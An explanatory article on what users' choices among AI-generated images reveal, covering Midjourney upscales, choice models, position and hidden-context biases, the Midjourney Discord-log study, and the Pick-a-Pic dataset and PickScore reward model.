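# What choosing one AI-generated image from several reveals, and what training on such choices does

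## What picking one generated image from several records

Text-to-image generators such as Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many products return several pictures for one prompt and let the user choose among them. Midjourney shows four by default, in a two-by-two grid, and the user can then enlarge one, ask for variations on it, save it, or run the prompt again. The images shown together for one prompt are a *candidate set*. Any action that singles out one of them is a *pick*.

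Picks made during ordinary use are a kind of *implicit feedback*, meaning evidence of preference that a company gets without asking anyone for a rating. Researchers have used them to score images and to train new generators because they are plentiful, cheap to collect, and made by people who have some reason to care about the result. One worry is that the log entry is the same whether a user picked an image because it showed what they had in mind (their *intent*) or because it was the best-looking of the four (its *aesthetic appeal*). Another is that a generator trained toward many people's picks may come to produce a narrower range of images, which is known as *homogenization*.

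### Why one prompt gives different images

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the prompt to guide each step. Midjourney's help page *Seeds* compares this noise to television static. A number called the seed determines the noise, and Midjourney picks a new seed for every prompt unless the user sets one. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* describes the same procedure for Firefly.

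The noise has so much influence because a prompt leaves nearly everything open. The word "jaguar" does not specify whether the picture should show the animal or the car, let alone the angle, the light, or whether the result should look like a photograph. Chance fills in whatever the user left out. The user may have firm views on some of these details and none on others. Often, these unwritten preferences first affect the result when the user picks an image.

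How much the candidates differ also depends on the *guidance scale*, a setting for how hard the prompt steers. At each step the model makes two estimates of the noise in the unfinished image, one with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference. The rule in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) amounts to

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} + \beta\,\left(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}\right)$$

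Here $\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{empty}}$ are the noise estimates with the prompt and with an empty one, $\beta$ is the guidance scale, and $\epsilon_{\text{guided}}$ is the estimate the generator uses to remove noise. At $\beta = 0$, the guided estimate is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Increasing $\beta$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to each step. The images become sharper and more faithful to the prompt, but common ways of depicting it increasingly replace rare ones. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, credits the method to Ho and Salimans (2022) and describes the same tradeoff between matching the prompt and producing diverse images.

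Part of the choice happens before the user sees anything. If a model ties "jaguar" more closely to cars, strong guidance may fill the grid with four cars. Midjourney gives users some control over this through its "chaos" setting, which runs from 0, the default, to 100. Midjourney's *Chaos / Variety* warns that images at higher values may not follow the prompt as closely.

### What a product can log

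An action that costs the user more is usually better evidence of what they wanted. Midjourney sells subscriptions partly as GPU time, the minutes its processors spend on a user's requests. The prices in the table come from Midjourney's *GPU Speed (Fast, Relax, Turbo)*, and the last column lists less obvious interpretations of each action.

| Action | Cost to the user | What else could explain it |
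|---|---|---|
| Upscale | Nothing to separate an image from the grid on Discord; about 2 GPU minutes to enlarge it | Repairing a flaw, needing a larger file, sharing a funny failure |
| Variation | Under 1 GPU minute | The image is close but wrong, or the user is exploring |
| Like | One click | Bookmarking the image for later |
| Download | One click | Backing up everything |
| Reroll (same prompt again) | About 0.8 GPU minutes for four standard images | Wanting more of a good thing |
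| Leaving | Nothing | Satisfaction, giving up, an interruption |

These prices also vary between users. Subscribers on the middle and upper plans can switch to Relax mode, where images use no paid minutes but can take up to half an hour to start. In that mode a reroll only requires waiting, while other users give up a small amount of paid time for it.

Researchers have relied on upscales more than any other action, but the meaning of an upscale has changed. In Midjourney's early versions, the buttons under the grid enlarged the chosen image and used GPU time. Since version 5, according to Midjourney's *Upscalers*, the same buttons only separate the image from the grid, free of charge, and enlarging it is a further request that can cost twice as much as the original four images. A log that spans both periods therefore mixes paid enlargements with free selections. The paid "Creative" upscale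 also redraws details and can correct an awkward hand, so some users will choose it to fix a flawed image. Images made in Midjourney's HD mode cannot be enlarged further, so people who work in that mode leave no paid upscales. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), which uses upscales as a sign of satisfaction, acknowledges that some people upscale an image because it is comically bad.

A variation request shows that the user preferred one image to the other three but was not satisfied with it as it was. Midjourney's *Variations* recommends subtle variations to users who like an image overall and want to change small areas, and strong ones to users who are exploring. A like is closer to plain approval, since Midjourney's *Creating on Web* describes the heart button as a way to mark favorites. Downloads can reveal almost nothing about which image a user preferred, because Midjourney's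 *Transitioning to Web* advertises downloading whole folders at once.

When none of the candidate images satisfies a user, the main evidence is that the user generates a new set or leaves. A dataset built only from picks omits this evidence.

### The case for training on upscales

In April 2023, Jim Fan (2023), an AI researcher at Nvidia, made the best-known argument for using this data. He reasoned that people upscale an image because they prefer it to the alternatives, so it would be wasteful not to turn those choices into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the generator to raise. The signal costs almost nothing to collect and is, in his words, "exactly aligned with what your user base wants". More users also make more picks, which improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. Fan thought Midjourney had been doing this on a massive scale, possibly the largest such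 effort for any image generator.

He presented that last part as a guess, and it should be treated as one. In *V8 Alpha*, the announcement of a test version, Midjourney told users that the best way to help was to open their images and mark each as one they liked or did not like. These explicit ratings let a user reject all four images, which picking one does not. The request doesn't show whether Midjourney also trains on upscales.

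As an argument about what a company *should* do, Fan's reasoning starts well, since most upscales probably do reflect a preference for one image over three others. But it goes wrong when it infers from this what the user base wants, because the best of four images may not be what a user wanted, and different users may want different things.

### A formula for choosing

To learn from picks, researchers need a model of how values turn into choices. The usual one goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who formulated it in 1959. Suppose each image $i$ in a candidate set $S$ has a value $v_i$ to the user. The Luce choice rule gives the probability of picking it as

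$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{v_j}}$$

With only two images, $a$ and $b$, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_a - v_b)}}$$

When two images have equal values, a person is equally likely to pick either. When one image's value is higher by 2, the person has an 88% chance of picking it. The rule therefore allows for some inconsistency, since people usually pick the image they value more but pick the other one more often when the values are close.

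In practice, researchers observe the picks and use the formula to find the values that make those picks most probable. A *reward model* is a neural network that estimates these values for images it wasn't trained on. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a preference score.

Adding 10 to the value of every image in the set, or subtracting 10, doesn't change any of the probabilities the formula gives. Picks therefore provide information only about differences within a set, not about whether the set as a whole was any good.

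### The set on offer and the place on the screen

Engineers who hoped to learn from clicks on web search results ran into this problem two decades ago. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, had students answer ten questions with Google while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. For some students, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results, which put poor links at the top of the page. These students looked further down the page but still clicked on worse links. Independent judges had ranked the results on each page by relevance, and among clicks in the top five positions, the average rank of the clicked link worsened from 2.67 to 3.27. The meaning of a click therefore depends on how good the results on the page are.

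The same holds for images, and the extreme case is a set that lacks the wanted image. Someone who wants the animal and gets four cars may reroll, leave, or, if they are in a hurry, take the least bad car. The Luce rule, as written, assumes that they always take an image, since its probabilities for the images on offer add up to 1. A researcher can add "none of these" as a fifth option with its own value, but only if the log records when people chose it.

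An option's position can also affect whether people choose it. In the search study, students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked far more on the first, partly because it was usually better. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, Joachims and colleagues compared clicks with the judges' opinions. When students clicked only one of the top two results, they chose the first in 19 of the 20 cases where it was more relevant, but chose the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where that one was more relevant. The counts are small, but the bias also appeared among students for whom the researchers had swapped the top two results. The students apparently trusted Google's ranking over their own judgment.

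The researchers addressed this problem by treating clicks as comparisons. If a student skipped a link and clicked one below it, they counted that as a preference for the lower link. These inferred preferences agreed with a judge's 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between two judges and 50% for guessing. This is good evidence for treating picks as relative preferences, as Bradley–Terry does.

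It is less certain how much of the position effect carries over to a grid of images. Xie, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Grid-based Evaluation Metrics for Web Image Search*, analyzed eye-tracking data from 40 people on image-search tasks. People looked longer at images in the middle columns than at those near the edges. Their attention also faded more slowly than in ordinary web search. On average, they looked at each position 1.06 times as long as at the next, compared with 1.48 times in web search. A two-by-two grid has no middle column, and all four images usually fit on one screen, so the effect there may be weak. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* reports an experiment with a more similar layout, in which people played games with payoffs shown at four places on a screen. Participants looked first at the top row in 68% of trials and at the left column in 59%. Yet they cooperated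 more when the cooperative option was at the bottom, so where people look first does not reliably predict which position their choices favor.

AI judges show a cruder version of the bias, so a company does not avoid it by replacing human picks with theirs. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the AI model Qwen chose among generated images for 300 prompts. When asked only for its choice, it picked the first image in 44.8% of cases, compared with the 27.8% that an even spread would have given.

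The damage depends on whether the product sorts its candidates. If images land in the grid at random, a habit of choosing the top-left corner favors no particular kind of picture. It makes differences between images harder to detect, but more data can make up for that. If a company instead puts its reward model's highest-rated images first, careless clicks will seem to confirm the model's ratings. The search study measured this effect for one method, which counted a clicked link as better than an unclicked one just below it. By that method, a person who blindly clicked the first result every time would have appeared to agree with the judges 62.4% of the time.

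### Intent, appeal and the jaguar

Even when the set is varied and position plays no part, a pick combines how appealing an image is with how well it matches the prompt. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, point out that an image can be striking and creative but miss the main intention of the prompt, or fulfill that intention without being striking or creative. What counts as a good match also depends on the purpose. A user may want photorealistic owls for a presentation and less realistic ones for a T-shirt, but write the same prompt for both. In the data these researchers used, nine people scored each image with a use in mind, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a set of slides. The researchers then averaged the scores into one number per image, which doesn't record the purpose.

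An image can also attract attention for reasons unrelated to the request. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of research on decisions, describes experiments in which changing an option's color or intensity led people to choose against their own earlier preferences. The brightest of four small pictures on a screen may have a similar advantage.

A small example, with made-up numbers, shows what happens when picks of this mixed sort come from people who want different things. Half of the users who type "jaguar" want the animal and half want the car. Each sees one picture of each. A picture that matches what the user wanted is worth 2, and a mismatch is worth 0. The car picture happens to be the more attractive one, which adds 0.5 to its value for everybody. The Bradley–Terry model then gives these picks:

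| | Value of animal picture | Value of car picture | Pick the animal | Pick the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want the animal | 2 | 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Users who want the car | 0 | 2.5 | 8% | 92% |
| All users together | | | 45% | 55% |

Each pick is excellent evidence of intent, since more than four in five animal seekers choose the animal even though the car is prettier. Overall, though, the picks favor the car 55 to 45. A reward model receives the same prompt from both groups and assigns each picture a single score, so it scores the car higher by about 0.21, even for the animal seekers. The effect of intent almost cancels out because the two groups want different things, and what remains is the car's half-point advantage in appeal, on which they agree.

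Under the Luce rule, adding images to the grid can also make individual picks worse. Someone who wants an animal has an 82% chance of picking it when the grid also has one car, but only a 60% chance when it has three equally attractive cars. This is probably a flaw in the rule, because the number of cars should matter little to someone who wants an animal. But researchers who fit the rule to sets full of near-duplicates will have this error in their results.

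A large enough majority for one reading of the word can outweigh the difference in looks. With the values in the table, the animal picture wins once more than about 57% of users want the animal. At 70% it wins by roughly 60 to 40, but now the 30% who want the car see the wrong picture ranked first, because no single ranking can serve both groups.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the general form of this situation in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a person's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as what a user meant by "jaguar". They proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry score to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the others. With two pictures, the one picked more than half the time ranks higher.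 The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. In real products, data is limited and the generator determines which images appear together.

A vote of this kind hardly reflects how much each user cares. Suppose instead that both pictures are equally attractive, and that 60% of users want the car, at a value of 2, while 40% want the animal, at a value of 4. The animal picture then has the higher average value, 1.6 against 1.2, but the car still wins the picks by about 54 to 46, because each user gets only one pick, however much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a college-advice chatbot learns to say little about a grant for low-income students because most of the people rating it are well off. They propose estimating a spread of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. For "jaguar", this would show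 that opinion is split, but not which users want the animal.

### Three meanings of "more alike"

Whether training on picks makes images more alike depends on which images one compares.

*Within one prompt*, homogenization means that running the same prompt again gives nearly the same picture. A generator that always produced the top-scoring image for "jaguar" would return only cars. Strong guidance can have a similar effect, even without training on picks. A generator that reproduced the 55-to-45 split would still produce both cars and animals, at least at first, though repeated retraining on picks may widen the gap.

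*Across prompts*, it means that pictures of unrelated things share a look. The half point of appeal probably causes this. If the car was picked more often because of its glossy light, and glossy pictures are also picked more often for other prompts, a reward model can learn to favor gloss in general, and pictures of teapots and street scenes will become glossy too. The pictures may still vary in what they show. Midjourney acknowledges some sort of house style in its V8 announcement, which says the company is still working on the model's "default" aesthetics and points users who want a plainer look to other settings.

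*Across users*, it means that people with different wishes or tastes get similar results, as when people who want an animal and people who want a car all get the same car. This can change independently of the other two. A *personalization profile*, a stored summary of a user's choices that steers their later images, could make each person's pictures more alike but more different from other people's. An experimenter who generates a hundred images from one prompt under a single account would detect neither change.

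## Midjourney upscales: the 2023 study of Discord logs

In early 2023, people used Midjourney by typing prompts into channels on the messaging app Discord. In the public channels, anyone could see the prompt, the four resulting images and any request to upscale one of them. Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend collected these messages for *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, which examines how people rewrite a prompt after seeing what it produced. Their logs predate Midjourney's version 5, so the numbers come from a generator that the company has since replaced, and the upscales are the older kind that used up GPU time.

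### Sorting prompts into threads

The researchers chose one of the "newbies" channels at random and scraped 693,528 prompts written between January 23 and March 1, 2023. Despite the name, experienced users posted there too. The researchers discarded prompts that contained a reference image, were not in English, or had no text or no matching picture, which left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. Activity varied widely, with 7,831 people writing a single prompt and 4,008 writing more than ten.

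They then grouped the prompts into *threads*, each meant to hold one person's attempts at one image. It is often hard to say where a thread ends. Someone who changes "kids" to "a kid" in a schoolyard scene may want a new picture or a better version of the old one. The researchers settled this with a rule about shared words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in two consecutive prompts by the same user, the prompts belong together when

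$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} > 0.3$$

or when one prompt contains the whole of the other. For example, one user asked for "cloaked man standing on a cliff looking at a nebula" and then for "destiny hunter, standing on a cliff, looking at blue and black star". The prompts share 6 of 15 distinct words, a ratio of 0.4, so they stay in one thread.

To check the rule, one of the researchers sorted 500 prompts by hand, and the rule's results agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). The rule produced 107,051 threads, which averaged 1.58 prompts each. Only 645 had ten or more.

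The rule detects similar wording but doesn't show whether the user had a fixed picture in mind. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes "exploratory" sessions, in which people try alternatives to see what comes out. Of the 60 most frequent single-term swaps it lists from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion logs, 33 looked exploratory, such as "man" for "woman" or "red" for "blue". Someone working this way may upscale an image they happen to like rather than one they set out to make.

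### One label for four images

For 25% of the prompts, users upscaled at least one image. Don-Yehiya and colleagues assumed that an upscaled image was good and matched what the user intended. They mention that some people upscale images as a joke or to document their creative process. They expected such cases to matter little overall, but did not count them.

A more serious limitation is that the published dataset, *Midjourney-Threads*, has no column showing which image the user chose. It links to the grid of four images, but each prompt has only one label, which is true if the user upscaled any image made from that prompt and false otherwise. The dataset therefore cannot help explain why a user chose one image over the other three, which is the comparison the Luce rule requires.

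It can support a comparison between grids that led to an upscale and grids that didn't, which picks within a grid can't provide. But a label of "false" (no upscale) is ambiguous. The user may have disliked all four images, asked for a variation on one of them, or been content with the small version.

These comparisons also include prompts from different people. If experienced users write longer prompts and upscale more readily, prompts that led to upscales will be longer on average even if length doesn't improve the images.

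### How well upscales can be predicted

The researchers next tested whether a computer could predict the label from the images alone or from the prompt alone. They balanced the data so that half the examples had led to an upscale, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An image classifier given the whole grid was right 55.6% of the time, and a text classifier built on the language model GPT-2 was right 58.2% of the time.

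Both classifiers were small, and the researchers did not tune them, so larger or tuned models would probably do better. Even so, the results suggest that general image quality explains only a little of the decision to upscale. Neither classifier received both the picture and the prompt, so neither could take into account how well they matched.

The prompt predicted upscales better than the pictures did. This may be because certain wording produces better images, or because the prompt indicates what people were making. If people designing logos need large files more often than people making dinosaur pictures for fun, the word "logo" will help predict an upscale regardless of how the images turned out.

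### What changed in the prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared prompts that led to an upscale with those that did not, to find out which features of the wording mattered. They also tracked these features over the first ten attempts in the 645 longest threads.

| Feature of the prompt | Upscaled | Not upscaled | Over ten attempts | Researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 | Rises | Added detail |
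| Words per sentence | 14.19 | 12.63 | Rises | Added detail |
| Depth of grammatical structure | 6.19 | 6.00 | Rises | Added detail |
| "Magic words" as a share of all words | 0.109 | 0.096 | Rises after an early dip | Model's language |
| Repeated words, relative to length | 0.040 | 0.035 | Rises | Model's language |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 | Falls | Model's language |
| Concreteness, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.2628 | 3.2629 | Not tracked | None |

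*Magic words* are terms such as "8K" and "highly detailed" that people add in the hope of a better picture, though they say little about what it should show. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2. For a prompt of $N$ words it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives each word after reading the ones before it. (In practice, GPT-2 works with pieces of words.) A perplexity of 2,000 means that the next word is, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 2,000 equally likely words.

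Every difference except the one in concreteness was statistically significant, but the differences are small, as the researchers say. Prompts that led to an upscale were about two words longer. With so many prompts, even a slight difference will be statistically significant, and the test they used treats prompts as independent although many came from the same people. The pattern held when they kept only prompts with Midjourney's default settings.

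The trends over ten attempts are more informative because they follow the same threads throughout. Most features had leveled off by the tenth prompt, but the share of magic words was still rising. These threads are only 0.6% of the total, though, and come from unusually persistent users. When the researchers included threads with as few as two prompts, the trends remained but were noisier.

The lengthening is the opposite of what happens between two people. In the experiments that inspired this study, one person repeatedly describes pictures to a partner, who has to pick out the right one. The descriptions become much shorter as the pair settle on names for things. Midjourney had no shared history with its users, so they had to spell everything out every time.

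Don-Yehiya and colleagues also report that prompts converged on a common length. Threads that grew longer had started short, threads that grew shorter had started long, and both ended up in a similar range. The researchers suggest that users may discover a "good" length. Part of this pattern would appear even if users learned nothing, which weakens the evidence. For example, if someone rolls a die twice, the first roll averages 2.3 when the second is higher and 4.3 otherwise.

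### Adding details or learning the model's language

The researchers offer two compatible explanations for these changes. Users may see an image, notice what they forgot to mention, and add it. They may also learn which wording Midjourney handles well and adopt it, perhaps without noticing.

The evidence that users added detail is fairly good. In one thread, a user changed "boy" to "young man 18 age" and added a laptop. Prompt length, words per sentence and grammatical depth all rose, as they should if people were describing more of the scene. But the prompts that led to an upscale were no more concrete, though they should have been if users were replacing vague words with specific ones.

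Longer prompts also went with images that people liked in other logs. *AI Art in Architecture* (Ploennigs and Berger, 2022) examines architectural prompts from a collection of about 40 million Midjourney queries. Prompts for most kinds of upscale averaged more than 33 terms, compared with 26 for images left as drafts, although this did not hold for the largest upscales. Xie, Pan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.197 between prompt length and rating in a separate dataset with explicit ratings, so length would account for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

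The evidence that users adopted the model's language is thinner, because each of the three features has another explanation:

- **Magic words.** The researchers compiled the list automatically. A word qualified if it appeared at least 1,000 times in the prompts and was at least 100 times as common there as in Google's collection of books. The resulting 175 words include "8k" and "octane", but also "dinosaur", "tattoo" and "watercolor", which plainly do describe the picture. Some of the rise in magic words could therefore be added detail.
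- **Perplexity.** GPT-2 is a text model and has no connection to Midjourney's taste in prompts. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, as the researchers acknowledge.
- **Repeated words.** A longer prompt gives more opportunities to repeat a word, and dividing by length doesn't fully correct for this.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the ten-attempt analysis on prompts written for Stable Diffusion. Every trend appeared again except the one for magic words, which was the most direct sign of adaptation.

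The researchers also had a captioning model describe the first image in each grid. Prompts that led to an upscale had contained more magic and repeated words than other prompts, but the captions for their grids contained slightly fewer. This may suggest that the words didn't describe extra content, since words that did might also have appeared in the captions. But the differences were tiny, and the first image was often not the one the user had upscaled.

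Later papers have sometimes treated the adaptation as settled. *Position* (2026), which argues that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, cites the study as evidence that users adopt magic words that improve image quality. The study found that these words were somewhat more common in prompts that led to an upscale, but it did not test whether adding them improves the images.

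### Experiments and later logs

Researchers can't cleanly separate these explanations using a log, because they don't know what each user was aiming for. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) removed that uncertainty by asking 1,893 participants to reproduce a given picture in at least ten attempts. They randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge.

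People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2 and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than filler. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the improvement. The other half came from how people had changed their prompts for the better model. Those changed prompts gave no clear benefit in DALL-E 2.

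This is the strongest evidence that users adapt to a generator, and it suggests that the two explanations overlap. People learned how much detail the model could handle and adapted by describing the target more fully.

The experiment also shows that rewriting a prompt to improve it can work against the user's intent. Participants needed a particular picture, and GPT-4's rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage because it added details nobody had asked for and sometimes changed the meaning. The rewritten prompts might still have produced attractive pictures.

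Ordinary users may learn less than paid participants with a clear goal. In *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhan, Ai and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 30,000 Stable Diffusion sessions and used automatic scoring models to compare images from the first and last prompts. Images from the last prompts scored little better, and quality depended mostly on how skilled the user was at the start. They suggest this is partly because a picture, unlike a page of search results, doesn't supply useful words. However, they treated the first prompt as the user's intent for the whole session, so if someone realized halfway through that they wanted a red coat and got one, the scores would not reflect that improvement.

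Chatbots reply in words, and people adapt to those words about as much as they would to another person's. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more often speakers use a noun when the other party has just used it. ChatGPT's users scored 0.141, slightly above the 0.10 to 0.13 found in conversations between people, while ChatGPT itself scored 0.442. Midjourney's users had no written replies to echo, so they must have found their magic words by experimenting or by copying other people's prompts.

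Copying seems to have strongly influenced how people worded their prompts. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) compared Midjourney prompts from mid-2022 with prompts from late 2023. The average length fell by about a third. "Cinematic" dropped from 7.2% to 2.1% of the phrases in prompts and "8k" from 5.4% to 2.7%, while "artstation", the name of a portfolio site for artists, fell out of the top ten. McCormack and colleagues say the likely reason is that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended such terms and newer generators no longer needed them. The number of users in their samples also grew twentyfold, so some of the change probably reflects newcomers with different habits.

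Midjourney later told users of version 6 to avoid "junk" such as "award winning" and "8k", according to The Decoder's *Midjourney v6 is now available for alpha testing*. The trend toward such magic words that Don-Yehiya and colleagues saw is therefore best understood as a habit of that period. Their broader claim, that users adjust to the generator they are using, holds up better.

Researchers could repeat the upscale comparison with a later collection from McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), which has more than 500,000 Midjourney prompts and a separate file of those chosen for upscaling. If these prompts date from the same period as the 2023 prompts above, many of the upscales will be free selections from the grid, so the results would not be directly comparable.

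### The warning about training on these prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that their logs seem to be a free source of human feedback. A company could take one upscaled and one non-upscaled image from each thread, attach the prompt that led to the upscale to both, and train a model to prefer the upscaled one. They advise caution because the user may have learned that prompt's wording from the generator.

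Suppose someone wants a picture of their street and has learned to add "cinematic, 8k". The training data will pair the image they liked with those words rather than with the plain description they would have given a friend. A generator trained on many such pairs would get better at responding to the jargon, which would give users more reason to write that way. People who describe things plainly would be poorly represented in the data.

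The researchers trained no model, so this is only a prediction. The later decline of magic words suggests that the loop, if it existed, did not lock users into the old vocabulary. A new generator trained on old logs could still learn outdated habits. *Midjourney-Threads* includes a version of each prompt without the magic words at the end, which is a partial remedy. Training on these versions would remove "8k" but not subtler changes, such as details a user left out because the generator kept getting them wrong.

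Another weakness of pairs built this way is that the two images usually come from different prompts. If the user added a laptop to the prompt on the third attempt, an image from the first attempt will probably lack one, and its absence will count in the training data as a failure to follow a prompt the generator had not yet received. A model could usefully learn from such pairs to include laptops when requested, but it would learn little about why people choose one image over another made from the same prompt.

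Even without retraining, shared vocabulary can make pictures more alike across users. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) studied millions of prompts posted over seven months on CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and their results. Wording became more repetitive as popular tags spread, even in monthly samples of equal size. Prompts with similar wording also went with similar images, as one would expect of any generator that follows its prompt. A company training on such logs would therefore start from images that users had already made more alike by copying one another.

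## Pick-a-Pic: choices by people who wrote the prompt

The published Midjourney logs show that a user upscaled an image from a grid, but not which one. A web app called Pick-a-Pic recorded which image users chose. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) write that they built the app because usually only companies could collect such choices on a large scale, so the public had no access to the data. People used the app to generate images from their own prompts, and the researchers published the prompts, images and choices with the users' consent.

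### A new challenger after every pick

A user typed a prompt and got two images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." The user could also declare a tie. After a pick, the app replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, until the user edited or cleared the prompt. The images came from several versions of Stable Diffusion at different guidance scales.

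These picks are not strictly implicit feedback, because the app asked users directly for a preference. But they did affect what the user got, since the chosen image stayed and the other disappeared. Kirstain and colleagues wanted judges who cared about the result, so they recruited volunteers through social media rather than paying crowd workers to judge prompts that meant nothing to them. They banned people who clicked implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once.

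Because the winner stays on screen, consecutive pairs share an image. Ten picks in a row therefore involve 11 images, rather than the 20 in ten separate pairs. If an image with a blue tint wins ten rounds, the data will contain ten apparent preferences for blue tints, even if the user kept the image for another reason.

The pairs also become more lopsided as a session goes on. If a user ranks images consistently and the generator stays the same, the survivor after nine images is the best of nine, so the tenth has only a 1 in 10 chance of beating it. Real users are less consistent, but in long sessions they should still mostly be comparing a strong image with an average one. Siththaranjan and colleagues' result about Borda count assumes random pairs, so it applies only loosely here.

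The sequence does have an advantage over a single grid. Someone who wants the animal but gets two cars for "jaguar" can pick the better-looking car and wait for another image. When an animal appears, they pick it because it matches what they meant, and it stays for the next comparison. Once both images show the animal, the choice depends on looks again, or on finer details of what the user had in mind. The dataset records all of these picks in the same way.

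Related picks also contain less information than their number suggests. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which examines the statistics of preference tests, gives a standard variance formula for correlated judgments. It implies that $n$ judgments with correlation $\rho$ are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Pick-a-Pic collected about 14.5 judgments per prompt. If their correlation were 0.1 (a made-up figure), they would be worth about 6 independent judgments.

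Kirstain and colleagues took two precautions against this. During training, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appeared, so a prompt with 100 pairs counted as much as a prompt with one. For testing, they used one pair per prompt and one prompt per user. Other prompts by the same users could still appear in the training data, but that would give little advantage to a reward model whose input doesn't identify the user.

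### Two images and a tie button

The researchers piloted three formats: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. They chose the last because it did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters, but they give no figures for the pilot. Some of the advantage in agreement may come from having fewer images to choose from, since two people choosing at random agree half the time with two images but only a quarter of the time with four.

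A tie button makes sense because many pairs are closely matched, and without one, many choices between them would be nearly random. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* looked at 5,016 combinations of a Pick-a-Pic prompt and two generators, each with at least ten clear picks. In 14.2% of them, the picks split 60 to 40 or closer. In this group, the typical split was 4.5 percentage points from even, and detecting a margin that small takes more than a thousand independent picks.

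A tie is still a relative judgment. It means that the user had no strong preference between the images, which could both be excellent or both be useless. The app therefore has no equivalent of "none of these", although a user who disliked both images could keep asking for replacements or rewrite the prompt.

By the time of the paper, the app had collected 968,965 rankings from 66,798 prompts and 6,394 users. The experiments used an earlier version of the dataset, from which the researchers had removed as much sexual and other unsafe content as they could. It had 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users, plus 500 examples each for validation and testing. Researchers still use a larger second version. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports 959,040 training pairs for it, while *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293.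 The counts probably differ because some researchers leave out ties.

### How PickScore learns from a pick

PickScore is the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on these choices. They started from CLIP-H, a version of a system called CLIP that learned from captioned images to tell which texts and images belong together. CLIP has one network that turns a text into a list of numbers and another that does the same for an image. PickScore keeps this design. Its score for prompt $x$ and image $y$ is

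$$s(x, y) = T \; E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)$$

where $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ are the two lists, the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, and $T$ is a scaling factor that the model also learns.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two images into predicted probabilities, $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_2$. Training then reduces the loss

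$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i \left(\ln p_i - \ln \hat{p}_i\right)$$

Here $p$ is $(1, 0)$ if the user picked the first image, $(0, 1)$ if they picked the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. (A term with $p_i = 0$ counts as zero.) If the first image's score is higher by 1, its predicted chance of being picked is 73%. The loss is then 0.31 if the user picked it, 1.31 if they picked the other one, and 0.12 if they declared a tie. Training on a pick therefore raises the chosen image's score relative to the other's, unless its predicted chance was already 100%, and training on a tie brings the two scores closer together.

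Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs. It used about 512,000 examples, which is less than one pass through the training set.

### Predicting someone else's choice

The test was to predict what users had chosen in 500 pairs the model had not seen.

| Predictor | Accuracy | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% | Pick-a-Pic choices |
| Human annotators | 68.0% | Their own judgment of the prompt and images |
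| Human Preference Score | 66.7% | Choices on Stability AI's Discord channel |
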